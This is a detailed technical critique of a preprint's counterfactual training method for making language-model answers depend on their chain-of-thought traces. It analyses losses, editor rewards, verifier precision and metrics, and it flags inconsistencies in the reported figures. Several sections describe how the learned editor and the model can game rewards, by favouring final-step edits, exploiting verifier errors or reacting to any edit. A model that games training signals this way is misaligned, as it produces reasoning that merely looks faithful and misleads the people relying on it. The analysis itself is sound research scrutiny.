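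A better test for this purpose would recompute the edited trace and compare its result with the correct answer, which the training program already has. It would accept "20 + 8 = 28" and reject the broken closing check. But the program would have to work out which steps use which numbers, which is harder in free text than checking equations one at a time.

### Choosing what to change

The simplest editor makes the same *fixed swap* every time, such as + to −. Akter and colleagues worry that a model could learn a superficial rule from this, such as ignoring plus signs. *Random swaps* change a randomly chosen operator, and *diverse swaps* draw on a wider range of replacements. A *learned editor* is a small model trained to choose the edits.

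They compare editors by counterfactual outcome sensitivity (COS), the percentage of correctly answered questions on which a logical edit to the trace changes the answer.

| Training | COS on GSM8K | COS on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| CSR, random swaps | 61.2 | 59.8 |
| CSR, fixed swaps | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| CSR, diverse swaps | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| CSR, learned editor | 85.1 | 84.6 |

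Most of the improvement doesn't need a learned editor. On GSM8K, the editor improves on diverse swaps by 3 points, and both results have a reported spread of more than 2 points either way. Random swaps did 10 points worse than fixed ones, which is odd because random swaps should be harder for a model to game. The two results come from separate comparisons, so something else may have differed between them.

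The figure of 61.2 for random swaps has a bigger problem. Akter and colleagues elsewhere describe the method as swapping a single, randomly selected operator, and there they report the same Llama-2-13B result that they otherwise credit to the learned editor, a COS of 85.1 with 80.5% accuracy. Either random swaps reach 85.1 and the learned editor adds nothing, or 61.2 is right and the 85.1 reported for random swaps is wrong or comes from a different procedure. The comparison can't settle which editor is best until someone reruns it.

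The number of edits per trace matters less. COS on GSM8K was 82.3 with one edit, 85.1 with two, 84.7 with three, 83.2 with four and 81.6 with five or more. On HotpotQA and ProofWriter, it peaked at three. The spreads overlap again, but the pattern is plausible. If a trace supports its answer in two ways, one edit leaves the other intact, so a second edit helps. With five edits, the trace may be so garbled that the model only has to detect that something is wrong.

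### Training the learned editor

The editor is a transformer like the language model, but tiny, with 6 layers and 256 numbers to represent each token. It reads the question and the trace and chooses an edit.

Training it isn't straightforward. In ordinary training, a program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Here the editor makes a discrete choice (this plus sign or that one), and there is no such thing as a slightly different choice to measure. Akter and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from trial and error. The editor assigns a probability to each possible edit and samples one. The training program tries that edit, computes a reward R, and adjusts the editor's weights to reduce

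L = −R · log P(edit)

A high reward makes the sampled edit considerably more likely next time, a low one makes it slightly more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. No one has to label good edits, because the verifier and the model's response supply the reward:

R = 1 (if the edit passes the gate) + 0.1 × KL divergence − 0.05 × edit length

For example, a one-token edit that shifts the answer distribution by a divergence of 1.8 earns a reward of 1 + 0.18 − 0.05 = 1.13 if it passes the gate and 0.13 if it doesn't. If the editor had given this edit a probability of 0.2 (log probability −1.61), the loss would be 1.82 with a pass and 0.21 without one, so passing would make the push towards repeating the edit almost nine times as strong.

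Training makes even the failed edit slightly more likely, because its reward of 0.13 is positive. Programmers usually subtract the average reward first to prevent this. If the average were 0.9, the two rewards would become 0.23 and −0.77, and the editor would learn to avoid the failed edit. The preprint's code listing omits this subtraction.

The code listing also gives a different reward, the KL divergence minus a penalty for length, with no term for the gate. With a penalty of 0.05 per token, the edit above would get a reward of 1.75 whether or not it broke the trace. An editor trained on this reward would learn to make any edit that shifts the answer, including edits that the gate then rejects. In the other formula, breaking the trace adds the same reward as 10 units of divergence. The two rewards create quite different incentives, so anyone trying to reproduce the method would need to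 know which one produced the results.

### Rewarding the editor for impact

Both formulas reward the editor more when the model's answer moves further, and the model's own loss rewards the same thing. The editor is therefore rewarded for finding broken steps to which the model already responds. Akter and colleagues describe the learned edits as "challenging counterfactuals", but an editor that challenged the model would look for broken steps that the model ignores.

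Suppose a trace has five steps. Breaking the last one shifts the answer distribution by 3.0, breaking the first shifts it by 0.1, and both one-token edits pass the gate. The editor's reward is 1.25 for breaking the last step and 0.96 for breaking the first, so it gradually learns to favour the last. The model then gets plenty of practice at responding to errors in its last step but hardly any with errors in its first, where it needed the training more.

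The reported behaviour fits this. The learned editor changed an operator in the final step in 72% of cases, compared with 30% for random swaps. A model could do well on such edits by reading only the last line of its trace. The editor may also favour the final step for a more benign reason. When it breaks an early step and leaves the later ones unchanged, they still contain the old results, and the model can reasonably follow those instead. Breaking the last step avoids most of that confusion.

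Researchers have studied a similar trap in *selective rationalization*, where one network, the selector, picks out part of a text and another, the predictor, has to answer from that part alone. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) explains the trap with a text of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector starts by choosing the second sentence, the predictor learns to use only that one. The predictor then does badly when given the first sentence, so the selector keeps choosing the second. Each network has a loss of 1 when both settle on the better sentence and 2 when both settle on the worse one. The loss rises from 2 to 10 if only the selector switches to the better sentence, and to 20 if only the predictor does.

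The problem also arises beyond this example. When the predictor is always the best one for the current selections, the training loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities. The low points of this dome-shaped function are at its edges, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can settle at the wrong edge. The proposed remedy adds a second predictor that sees a weighted mixture of the whole text. It eased the problem in experiments, but *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) argues that existing methods reduce the risk without eliminating it, and make training harder in other ways.

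The proof doesn't carry over to CSR, where the model reads the entire trace, not just the part the editor selected. The incentive is similar, though, since the two networks share a reward and each adapts to the other. One obvious precaution would be to choose some edits at random, so that training covers every step.

There are also reasons to reward impact. Many random swaps change operators that don't matter to the answer, and an editor that avoids them wastes less training. When Akter and colleagues removed the KL term from the editor's reward, COS fell by an average of 12.2 points. The term also protects somewhat against a bad verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts a harmless edit, a good model won't respond to it, so the editor gets a little less reward. An editor rewarded for edits that the model doesn't respond to would find these harmless edits instead.

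However, the KL term is a weak safeguard at its published size. A harmless one-token edit that the verifier mistakes for a break, and that doesn't affect the answer, still gets a reward of 0.95, compared with 1.13 for the real break in the earlier example. Training can therefore push the editor toward edits that exploit the verifier's mistakes, and the verifier may be less precise on those edits than on ordinary ones.

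### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can reject an edit that really broke the trace, or accept one that didn't. A wrongful rejection loses one opportunity to train, but a wrongful acceptance does more harm because it rewards the model for changing an answer that the trace still supports. Precision, the share of accepted edits that really broke the trace, measures this second error.

Akter and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of lower precision. All the figures are percentages.

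| Dataset | Verifier | Precision | COS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic rules | 94.2 | 85.1 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | Heuristic | 78.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K | Pattern matching | 61.3 | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| HotpotQA | Entailment model | 91.7 | 84.6 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA | Text similarity | 74.2 | 78.1 | 76.9 |
| HotpotQA | Keywords | 58.9 | 69.3 | 76.5 |

They describe the decline as graceful, and they back this up with a mathematical result about noisy verifiers. Let q be the probability that the editor breaks the trace and the verifier accepts the edit. Count the reward as the KL divergence when this happens and as zero otherwise. If the average divergence over these edits is μ, the average reward over all training examples is qμ. The loss multiplies the reward by a weight λ, so a verifier that makes mistakes has the same effect as reducing λ to

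λ_eff = q · λ

If the editor produces a real break 90% of the time, the verifier accepts 80% of real breaks, and λ is 0.5, the effective weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The result also allows for accepted edits that have less effect than ideal ones. If their average divergence is lower by Δ, the average reward is at least q(μ − Δ).

All this is true, but it covers only the less harmful error. The calculation sets the reward to zero unless the edit is a real break, whereas the training program pays out whenever the gate passes, including when the verifier has accepted a harmless edit. Let h be the share of examples on which that happens and ν the average divergence on them. The average reward is then

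qμ + hν

The second part is reward for responding to harmless edits. It can only add to the total, so the guarantee of a minimum reward still holds however many of these edits get through. A verifier that called every edited trace invalid would even raise q to its maximum. Akter and colleagues say the verifier should be conservative, with few wrongful acceptances, but the formula doesn't penalise one that isn't.

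The problem grows as precision falls. Suppose half of all training examples pass the gate and λ is 0.5. At 94.2% precision, the effective weight is 0.236 on real breaks and 0.015 on harmless edits. At 61.3%, the weights are 0.153 and 0.097, so training pushes the model to react to harmless edits nearly two-thirds as strongly as to real breaks.

COS doesn't reflect this damage, because it counts only how often the answer changes after edits that are supposed to matter. A model that changed its answer after every edit would get a perfect score. Accuracy doesn't reflect it either, because the model reads its own unedited trace in that test. The comparison of verifiers would need a third column showing how often the answer stays the same after a harmless edit.

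Another analysis by Akter and colleagues suggests that the damage is real. In 15.2% of GSM8K test examples, they found that the edit changed an operator with no causal role in the answer. The CSR model gave a different answer on 47.3% of these, compared with 89.2% when the operator did have a causal role. If these operators really were irrelevant, the answers shouldn't have changed, so 47.3% is far too high. Akter and colleagues instead treat the figure as a weakness of CSR because they think it should be higher.

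Tests with deliberate errors in identifying operators support the same conclusion. COS on GSM8K was 85.1 with no errors, 79.4 when 20% of the identifications were wrong, and 58.3 when half were. Even 58.3 is more than twice the 22.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. The correct half of the edits may account for this gain, or the model may have learned to give a different answer when a trace is edited, relying less on what the edit changed.

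### Finding operators in ordinary prose

Arithmetic has a short list of operators, most with natural opposites. In a biomedical abstract, it's much less clear which words the argument depends on or what should replace them. For PubMedQA, a set of questions about such abstracts, Akter and colleagues defined the operators by hand, using a program that recognises medical entities (diseases, treatments, symptoms, anatomical structures and diagnostic procedures), a list of 25 causal verbs such as "prevents", and 15 phrases that describe evidence, such as "supports" or "contradicts". This gave an average of 3.2 operators per trace. With entities alone, COS was 43.2. Adding the causal verbs raised it to 58.6, and adding the evidence phrases raised it to 67.3.

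They also tried to discover operators automatically. They trained a small language model, based on BERT, to predict which tokens would most change the main model's answer distribution if altered. They then clustered those tokens into categories, including negations ("not", "without"), causal relations ("caused", "prevented") and time markers ("before", "after").

| Operators for PubMedQA | Precision (%) | COS | Accuracy (%) |
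|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by hand | 100.0 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| Found with rules and entity recognition | 78.3 | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Discovered automatically | 74.1 | 58.9 | 69.5 |

Automatic discovery scored 8.4 points lower on COS but removed all the manual work, which looks like a good trade. The 100% for manual operators is presumably true by definition, though, since the hand-made list is the standard for the other two. Akter and colleagues say that CSR reliably beats older token-removal methods only when operator precision is above 78%, which automatic discovery doesn't reach. Its precision varied by category, from 89.2% for medical interventions to 66.7% for words such as "showed" and "indicated".

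The discovery method has the same problem as rewarding the editor for impact, because it selects tokens that already affect the answer. If the model has been ignoring the word "not", changing "not" has little effect, so the classifier learns to skip it and CSR never trains the model to pay attention to it. A hand-made list avoids this because its author chooses words by meaning.

### Rules for an admissible edit

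A large language model can write the edits instead, as in several recent tests of faithfulness. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) describes using Mistral Large to rewrite each intermediate step in turn while the others stay fixed, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes creating up to five versions of a trace with corruptions at different positions. Working through the positions avoids the learned editor's strong preference for the last step. *RFEval* (2026), a faithfulness benchmark, also uses prompts that require the language model to explain the flaw it inserted, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to check.

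These edits still need a verifier. In the Mistral experiment, one of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen edits to see whether they were plausible and factually different from the original steps. That check is useful, but the conclusion can still hold even when a step is factually different.

Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose much stricter rules. Their score, for mathematical traces, depends partly on whether the answer responds to edits, and an edit has to meet five conditions before it counts:

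- It changes one claim in one step and leaves everything else as it was. The program that writes the edit can't see the original answer.
- It changes at most 20% of the step's tokens. More exactly, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version, is no more than 0.20.
- The new claim keeps the same units, entities and type. A number replaces a number, for instance, and the edit causes no unrelated contradictions.
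- The step remains grammatical and doesn't reveal the answer that the edit should produce.
- A symbolic checker accepts the edit if a program can execute the claim. Otherwise two validators, neither of which wrote the edit, both have to accept it.

The limit on edit length is strict for bare equations. "20 − 8 = 12" has five tokens, so changing the sign uses the whole 20% allowance, and changing the 12 as well brings the total to 40%. In a 17-token sentence, the same two changes come to about 12%, well within the limit.

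"20 + 8 = 28" would still fail, because it reveals the expected answer. A model could copy the 28 without doing the sum, which shouldn't count as reasoning in a test. The rule may be too strict for training, since copying from the trace is still better than ignoring it.

Shukla and colleagues record which way the answer should move, and the validators accept or reject the edit, before anyone sees the model's response. Of their rules, this one has the most to offer CSR because it prevents edits from being accepted for producing the desired effect. CSR's verifier also judges the trace without seeing the response, but its editor learns from the response, so an edit's effect on the answer still influences which edits the verifier sees.

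These rules would reject many edits. Shukla and colleagues, who have published a plan but no results, assume for planning purposes that 55% of proposed edits will qualify. Their score requires at least two admissible edits per trace, so 42.5% of traces would fall short with three attempts and 13.1% with five. CSR could be less affected because it needs only one good edit per trace and can train on the ordinary loss when it has none. By the noisy-verifier formula, accepting 55% of edits would reduce a λ of 0.5 to an effective 0.275, and raising λ to about 0.91 would compensate.

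## Writing the loss and running the training

When an edit passes the gate, the training program computes a loss from the model's response and adjusts the weights to reduce it. CSR's formula for this loss is short, but some of its effects are hard to see without a worked example.

### One training step

For each question, the algorithm that Akter and colleagues give runs as follows:

1. The model reads the question X, samples a trace T and then samples an answer.
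2. The program feeds X and T back into the model and records the answer distribution, P(Y | T, X).
3. It computes the task loss, which is the ordinary loss on the correct answer.
4. The editor turns T into T′, and the verifier judges both traces. If the pair fails the gate, the program skips to step 7 with the task loss alone.
5. In a second forward pass, the model reads X with T′, which gives P(Y | T′, X).
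6. The program computes the KL divergence between the two distributions, multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the task loss.
7. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total.

For an edit that passes the gate, the total loss is

L = −log P(correct answer | T, X) − λ · KL( P(Y | T, X) ‖ P(Y | T′, X) )

The answer that the model sampled in step 1 never enters the formula, which uses only the probabilities.

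Computing the divergence requires a list of possible answers. Akter and colleagues use number tokens for arithmetic, passages from the documents for HotpotQA, and the answer labels for classification tasks. Llama-2 splits numbers into digits, and a distribution over the first digit alone would not distinguish 12 from 17, so an implementation has to score whole numbers.

### The crayon problem in numbers

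We can group the answers to the crayon problem into 12, 28 and everything else. If the model gives these groups probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 with the valid trace, the task loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.105. With λ = 0.5, four possible responses to the broken trace score as follows.

| Probabilities after the edit (12, 28, other) | KL divergence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
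| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.804 | −0.797 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 1.804 | −0.797 |
| 0.001, 0.0005, 0.9985 | 6.203 | −2.996 |

For the second row, the divergence is

0.90 · ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.80) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.10) = 1.978 − 0.139 − 0.035 = 1.804

and the total loss is 0.105 − 0.5 × 1.804 = −0.797. A negative loss causes no difficulty, since training only tries to make the number smaller.

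The second row (an answer of 28) and the third (some other number) score the same, as 28 and 7 did in the earlier example. In the last row, the model has almost ruled out both 12 and 28, the only two answers the broken trace supports, and it earns more than three times the reward it gets for answering 28.

The reward has no upper limit. Each tenfold cut in the probability of 12 lowers the total loss by about another 1.04. But the task loss can't fall below zero, so the model can gain at most 0.105 on this question by improving its original answer. Akter and colleagues smooth probabilities close to zero, which limits the reward in practice, but the limit may be very high. If no answer's probability could fall below one in a million, the divergence could still reach about 12.7.

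The reward also differs from COS, which counts changed answers, because the divergence has no upper limit. Suppose the model already answers 28 on the broken trace. Cutting the probability of 12 from 0.10 to 0.01 and moving the difference to 28 adds 2.07 to the divergence but nothing to COS. Now suppose the answer changes on a second, similar question, where the new probabilities are 0.40 for the original answer, 0.50 for the new one and 0.10 for the remainder. This adds one changed answer to COS but only 0.58 to the divergence.

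### Where the reward pushes hardest

A language model gives each answer a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. For the broken trace, the KL term pushes each raw score by λ times the difference between the answer's probability after the edit and before it.

In the first row of the table, the push on 12 is 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.90) = −0.01. In the second, it is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.90) = −0.40, forty times as strong. A model that ignored its trace would have identical distributions and get no push. The KL term is therefore good at strengthening an existing dependence on the trace but poor at creating one. The learned editor has a similar bias.

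The push on the wrong answers is larger for whichever one is gaining. In the second row it is +0.375 on 28 and +0.025 on the rest, and in the third row these values are swapped. If the model's arithmetic already makes 28 slightly more likely, the loss will amplify that, which may be why the published example ends at 28, though it would amplify a slight lean towards 7 in the same way.

A loss with a margin avoids both problems. One comes from emotion recognition, in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), where a model judges an emotion from "action units", which are movements of particular facial muscles. A graph records which units should raise or lower the score for each emotion. During training, the program removes a relevant unit and computes

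max(0, γ − s · (score before − score after))

where s is +1 or −1 according to the graph and γ is the margin. With γ = 1 and s = +1, a fall of 0.2 in the score gives a loss of 0.8, a fall of 1 gives zero, and anything beyond that earns nothing extra. A rise of 0.2 gives 1.2, because the score moved the wrong way. The push is at full strength until the response is large enough, and then it stops. (The gap term in FRODO has the same shape.)

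Another term penalizes any change in the score caused by removing an irrelevant unit. The penalty is the square of the change, so a change of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.04.

CSR could adopt the margin without new information. Adopting the direction would be harder, because someone would have to supply the 28. A penalty for responding to irrelevant edits would be fairly easy to add, since the verifier already identifies edits that leave the trace valid and the gate currently discards them.

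### Other measures of the shift

Akter and colleagues tried three alternatives to KL divergence. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it can't exceed 1. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to the mean of the two, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far.

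| Probabilities after the edit (12, 28, other) | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.704 | 0.185 | 0.57 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.804 | 0.388 | 0.80 |
| 0.001, 0.0005, 0.9985 | 6.203 | 0.587 | 0.95 |

The two bounded measures give much less extra reward for the extreme response in the last row. Total variation also does better at the start. On the first row, before multiplying by λ, it pushes the score of 12 down by 0.106, compared with 0.02 for KL. But neither measure gives more reward for 28 than for another wrong answer. Wasserstein distance requires a definition of how far apart two answers are. If that were the numerical difference, an answer of 7,000 would get far more reward than 28.

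The results on GSM8K were close.

| Measure in the loss | COS (%) | Accuracy (%) | Epochs to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 85.1 | 80.5 | 2.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 83.7 | 80.3 | 2.9 |
| Total variation | 82.4 | 80.1 | 3.2 |
| Wasserstein | 81.9 | 79.8 | 3.4 |

COS has a reported spread of 2.3 to 2.9 points in each row, so the ranking means little. Akter and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters, though they rate KL and Jensen–Shannon as more stable in training than the other two. KL's stability is a little surprising, because it is the only one of the four measures that can grow without limit on a fixed list of answers.

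The Jensen–Shannon result is harder to explain. This divergence is about a quarter of KL for small shifts and about a fifth for the switch to 28. At λ = 0.5, it should therefore act roughly like KL at λ = 0.1, where Akter and colleagues report a COS of 45.2, but they report 83.7 for Jensen–Shannon. They may have raised λ to compensate, but they give 0.5 as the setting for all experiments. Two of the four runs also converged after more than three epochs, although every run was stated to last three.

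Besides reducing accuracy, pulling the answer towards an even spread seems to penalise a model for following the trace almost as much as for ignoring the edit. In the crayon example, the divergence from an even spread is 0.46 for the model that follows the trace to 28 (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) and 0.65 for the one that stays on 12 (0.88, 0.06, 0.06). The objective does have a natural stopping point, since the penalty reaches zero when the three probabilities are equal.

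### What the gradient changes

Training reduces the loss using its gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Both terms of CSR's loss measure the probability of an answer *given* a trace. The trace is treated as fixed text, so no gradient passes back through the sampling that produced it.

CSR therefore gives the model no direct reward for writing a better trace. Training on the steps themselves, as in process supervision, would raise the probability of good steps. Doing the same with CSR's loss alone would require an extra term that makes low-loss traces more likely, as the editor's training does for edits.

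This limitation has a benefit, because CSR puts no direct pressure on the model to write low-loss traces. A model under that pressure might learn to write fragile traces that any edit would break, since these would earn a large KL reward. Even under CSR, training on answers can still change how the model writes traces, because the same weights produce both, and no term in the loss prevents this.

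The KL term can also affect the model's answer on the original trace. The divergence grows if the model becomes less sure of 12 after the edit or surer of 12 before it. In Akter and colleagues' code listing, gradients flow into both distributions, while their listing for the editor's reward blocks the gradient. With the crayon numbers and a switch to 28, the KL term pushes the score for 12 on the original trace up by 0.18, more than the 0.10 from the task loss.

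Consistent with this, the reported final loss was 0.42 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.38 after CSR, even though accuracy was slightly lower with CSR. These figures presumably cover only the task loss, because frequent large shifts in the answer would have made the total loss negative. Greater confidence in the original answers could explain the lower loss, although the spreads overlap. There is no sign of overconfidence on HotpotQA, where the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 5.8 to 5.1 points.

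A more basic concern is that gradients may not flow through CSR's second pass. Akter and colleagues write that CSR needs hardly any extra GPU memory because the program doesn't have to store intermediate activations from that pass, which are the values inside the network used to compute gradients. Without them, the gradient can't reach the answer on the broken trace. The KL term could then directly only make the model more confident on the original trace, which isn't the purpose of the method. The program could instead discard the activations and recompute them when needed, a common technique that saves memory but takes more time. Anyone reproducing CSR should check that gradients flow through the second pass.

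### Right answers after wrong reasoning

When a trace fails the gate, the program still applies the task loss, which works against what CSR is meant to teach. Suppose the model's own trace ends with "20 − 8 = 15". A model that depends on its trace might give 15 a probability of 0.90 and 12 a probability of 0.05. Its task loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00, which pushes it strongly towards 12. A model that ignores the trace and gives 12 a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.105, so the loss favours the shortcut in this example. It favours error repair just as much, because a model that corrects the sum and answers 12 gets the same low loss.

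When a trace contains a mistake, the loss rewards the correct answer if the model made the mistake, but rewards moving away from that answer if the editor made it. For example, "20 + 8 = 12" might appear in training in both ways while the model gives the correct answer, 12, a very low probability. The task loss then pushes the score of 12 up by nearly 1 each time the model wrote the error, and the KL term pushes it down by about 0.45 (λ times the original probability of 0.90) each time the editor inserted it. The net push is upward if the model's own errors are more than about 45% as common as the editor's.

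The editor's errors probably outnumber the model's by more than that. Only 8–12% of the original traces were incoherent, whereas Akter and colleagues' program could find an operator to edit in 85–95% of traces. The KL term should therefore prevail when the two kinds of error look identical.

Most planted errors won't look like the model's own. When the editor changes an operation, it leaves the old result in place ("20 + 8 = 12"), while a model that chooses the wrong operation usually computes the result correctly ("20 + 8 = 28"). With enough training, a model could learn to respond to planted errors and still ignore its own faulty reasoning.

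Skipping the task loss when v(T) = 0 could reduce the conflict, and the verifier already computes v(T). The model would then learn nothing from questions on which it reasons badly. Replacing the faulty trace with a correct one would keep those examples in training, but someone would have to supply the correct traces.

### Choosing the weight

The weight λ sets how much a shift in the answer counts in the loss relative to the probability of the correct answer. Akter and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Each cell below gives COS followed by accuracy, both in per cent. The row for λ = 0 is ordinary fine-tuning.

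| λ | GSM8K | HotpotQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 / 81.3 | 25.1 / 78.1 | 19.8 / 76.8 |
| 0.1 | 45.2 / 81.1 | 42.8 / 77.9 | 41.3 / 76.5 |
| 0.3 | 78.3 / 80.7 | 74.6 / 77.4 | 73.2 / 76.1 |
| 0.5 | 85.1 / 80.5 | 84.6 / 77.2 | 82.3 / 76.1 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 / 80.3 | 85.1 / 77.0 | 82.8 / 75.9 |
| 0.8 | 83.2 / 79.1 | 82.7 / 75.8 | 80.4 / 75.2 |
| 1.0 | 78.9 / 76.8 | 79.2 / 73.6 | 76.3 / 73.8 |

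Up to 0.5, the trade-off looks very favourable. On GSM8K, COS rises by almost 63 points while accuracy falls by 0.8 points, or about 11 of the 1,319 test questions. Above 0.6, both COS and accuracy get worse, and at 1.0 accuracy is 4.5 points (about 59 questions) below ordinary fine-tuning.

Akter and colleagues chose 0.5 as the best value. COS peaks at 0.6 on all three datasets, but it is less than a point higher than at 0.5, so their choice is reasonable. Their written summary fits the table less well. They call the gains below 0.5 minor, but COS on GSM8K has already risen by 56 points at 0.3. They also say that values above 1.0 harm accuracy, but the table already shows considerable harm by 1.0.

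They say they chose λ on a GSM8K validation set, which should be separate from the final test questions. But the COS and accuracy in the row for λ = 0.5 are identical to their main test results. They may have run the whole comparison on the test questions, or copied the test results into the table. Choosing λ on the test set would inflate the headline figure only slightly, because COS hardly varies between 0.5 and 0.7.

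COS falls at high λ, even though a larger weight rewards the model more for changing its answers. The missing ceiling may be part of the reason. As λ grows, more of the available reward comes from pushing down answers that have already changed, which doesn't raise COS. Training also becomes less stable. The next table compares runs on three signs of trouble: the final loss, how much the loss fluctuates, and the gradient norm, which measures the size of the correction computed from the loss.

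| Training | Epochs to converge | Final loss | Variance of the loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.0012 | 1.7 |
| CSR, usual setting | 2.8 | 0.38 | 0.0018 | 2.1 |
| CSR, λ = 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.51 | 0.0034 | 3.4 |

At λ = 1.5, the corrections are twice as large as in ordinary fine-tuning and the loss fluctuates nearly three times as much. The model also takes 4.2 epochs to converge, so a three-epoch run would stop too early. Some of the decline at high λ may therefore be due to incomplete training.

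In the worst cases, the answer distribution collapses and the model produces degenerate output. Akter and colleagues attribute 8.7% of the 2,847 failures they examined to this collapse, mostly in smaller models or after aggressive edits. They suggest changing λ gradually, limiting the size of each correction, and using models of at least 7 billion parameters. These measures fixed 55.8% of the 251 cases where they tried them. For questions with tempting shortcuts, they recommend a high λ of 0.8 to 1.2, even though average results are already worse in that range.

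### Keeping the cost down

All the reported experiments ran on eight A100 GPUs and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to reduce the resources needed for training. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. The *rank*, which is the width of those narrow matrices, was 8. A typical matrix in Llama-2-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million weights. Its correction has 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920 weights, about 0.3% as many. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, was 0.00001. That rate is common when training every weight, but LoRA usually uses rates around ten times higher.

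CSR has to process an extra trace for each example, so it takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues reduce the extra compute in two ways. A *warm start* uses only the task loss for the first part of training and adds the KL term later. A *token subset* restricts CSR to the last 30% of the operators and operands in the trace. They tested both methods together on HotpotQA, scoring answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

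| Training | F1 | COS (%) | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4 | 28.1 | none |
| CSR throughout | 74.8 | 81.2 | 92.5% |
| CSR with both savings | 75.1 | 80.5 | 8.7% |

The 92.5% is about what one would expect, because computing gradients through a second trace nearly doubles the work. Akter and colleagues round the lower figure to 9% in their January 2026 revision. They also estimate 15–20% for a second forward pass without either of the two savings, but this is plausible only if the program doesn't compute gradients through that pass, which again raises the doubt about the missing activations.

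The preprint's other results supposedly come from the version with the lower overhead, but they give a COS of 84.6 on HotpotQA instead of 80.5. The 8.7% overhead also doesn't include the slower convergence. A developer who trained until the loss settled would need 2.8 epochs instead of 2.3, which brings the total overhead to about 32%.

Most of the saving must come from the warm start, which leaves very little training with the KL term. If the token subset saved nothing, CSR could be active for only about 9% of the steps (8.7 divided by 92.5). If the subset cut the cost of each step to 30%, that share would rise to about 31%. On GSM8K, which has 7,473 training questions, CSR would then be applied to between 2,100 and 7,000 examples over three epochs. A rise in COS from 22.4 to 85.1 in less than one pass through the data, at a low learning rate, would be remarkable. It could happen if the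 model already knew how to follow a trace and needed only a little training to do so.

Akter and colleagues also recommend the warm start so that the model learns to write coherent traces before CSR begins. But the task loss scores only the answer, so it can't directly train the model to write coherent traces, and they blame this kind of training for shortcuts.

The code that Akter and colleagues list for the token subset doesn't appear to save any computation. It computes the full KL divergence and then multiplies it by a mask that marks the last operators. Because the divergence is one number for the whole example, averaging it over the marked tokens returns the same number. Confining the edits to the end of the trace could save computation, because the model can then reuse its work on the unchanged beginning. This would also concentrate the training even more on the last steps, where the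 learned editor already makes most of its changes.

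## Measuring whether the answer depends on the trace

Akter and colleagues judge CSR mainly by COS, the percentage of initially correct answers that change when the trace is edited. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A program edits the trace for each of those 800, and 680 of the answers change. COS is 680 / 800, or 85%.

### What the restriction to correct answers hides

This calculation excludes the 200 wrong answers. If none of them responded to an edit, the rate over all 1,000 questions would be 68%, and if all of them did, it would be 88%. People most need a faithful trace when the answer is wrong, because they will look for the mistake in the steps.

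The restriction also means that COS covers different questions for different models. The questions a weak model gets right are mostly easy ones, and Jia and Mu found that answers depend least on the trace when the task is easy. A weak model's COS could therefore be low just because its questions are easier.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a valid trace. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) had three language models grade every step in traces from three small open models. Each step could score 0, 0.5 or 1, and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. On GSM8K, between 44.3% and 62.7% of the correct answers came with a flawed trace. In one example, a model correctly gave 15% of 80 as 12, but its trace calculated this as 80 × 0.2 = 12. These percentages are rough because the cutoff is strict for short traces (one wrong step out of four gives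 0.75) and agreement between the graders was only moderate.

CSR's gate skips invalid traces in training, but the definition of COS doesn't exclude them. If a model reached the right answer despite one error in its trace, it may well do so despite a second, so we learn little from introducing one. Separate figures for valid and invalid traces would be easier to interpret.

### Paraphrases and deletions

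COS alone can't distinguish sensitivity to errors from sensitivity to any change. Akter and colleagues therefore also report *semantic input similarity* (SIS), the percentage of correctly answered questions on which the answer stays the same after a paraphrase or synonym substitution. A model that ignores its trace can score 100% on SIS and 0% on COS, so neither measure is enough on its own. With a COS of 85% and an SIS of 90%, harmful edits change 85% of answers and harmless ones change 10%.

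The comparison works only if both kinds of edit are made to the trace. The definition of SIS doesn't specify this, and the word "input" suggests that the question may be paraphrased instead. A model could react to every change in its trace and still answer a reworded question consistently.

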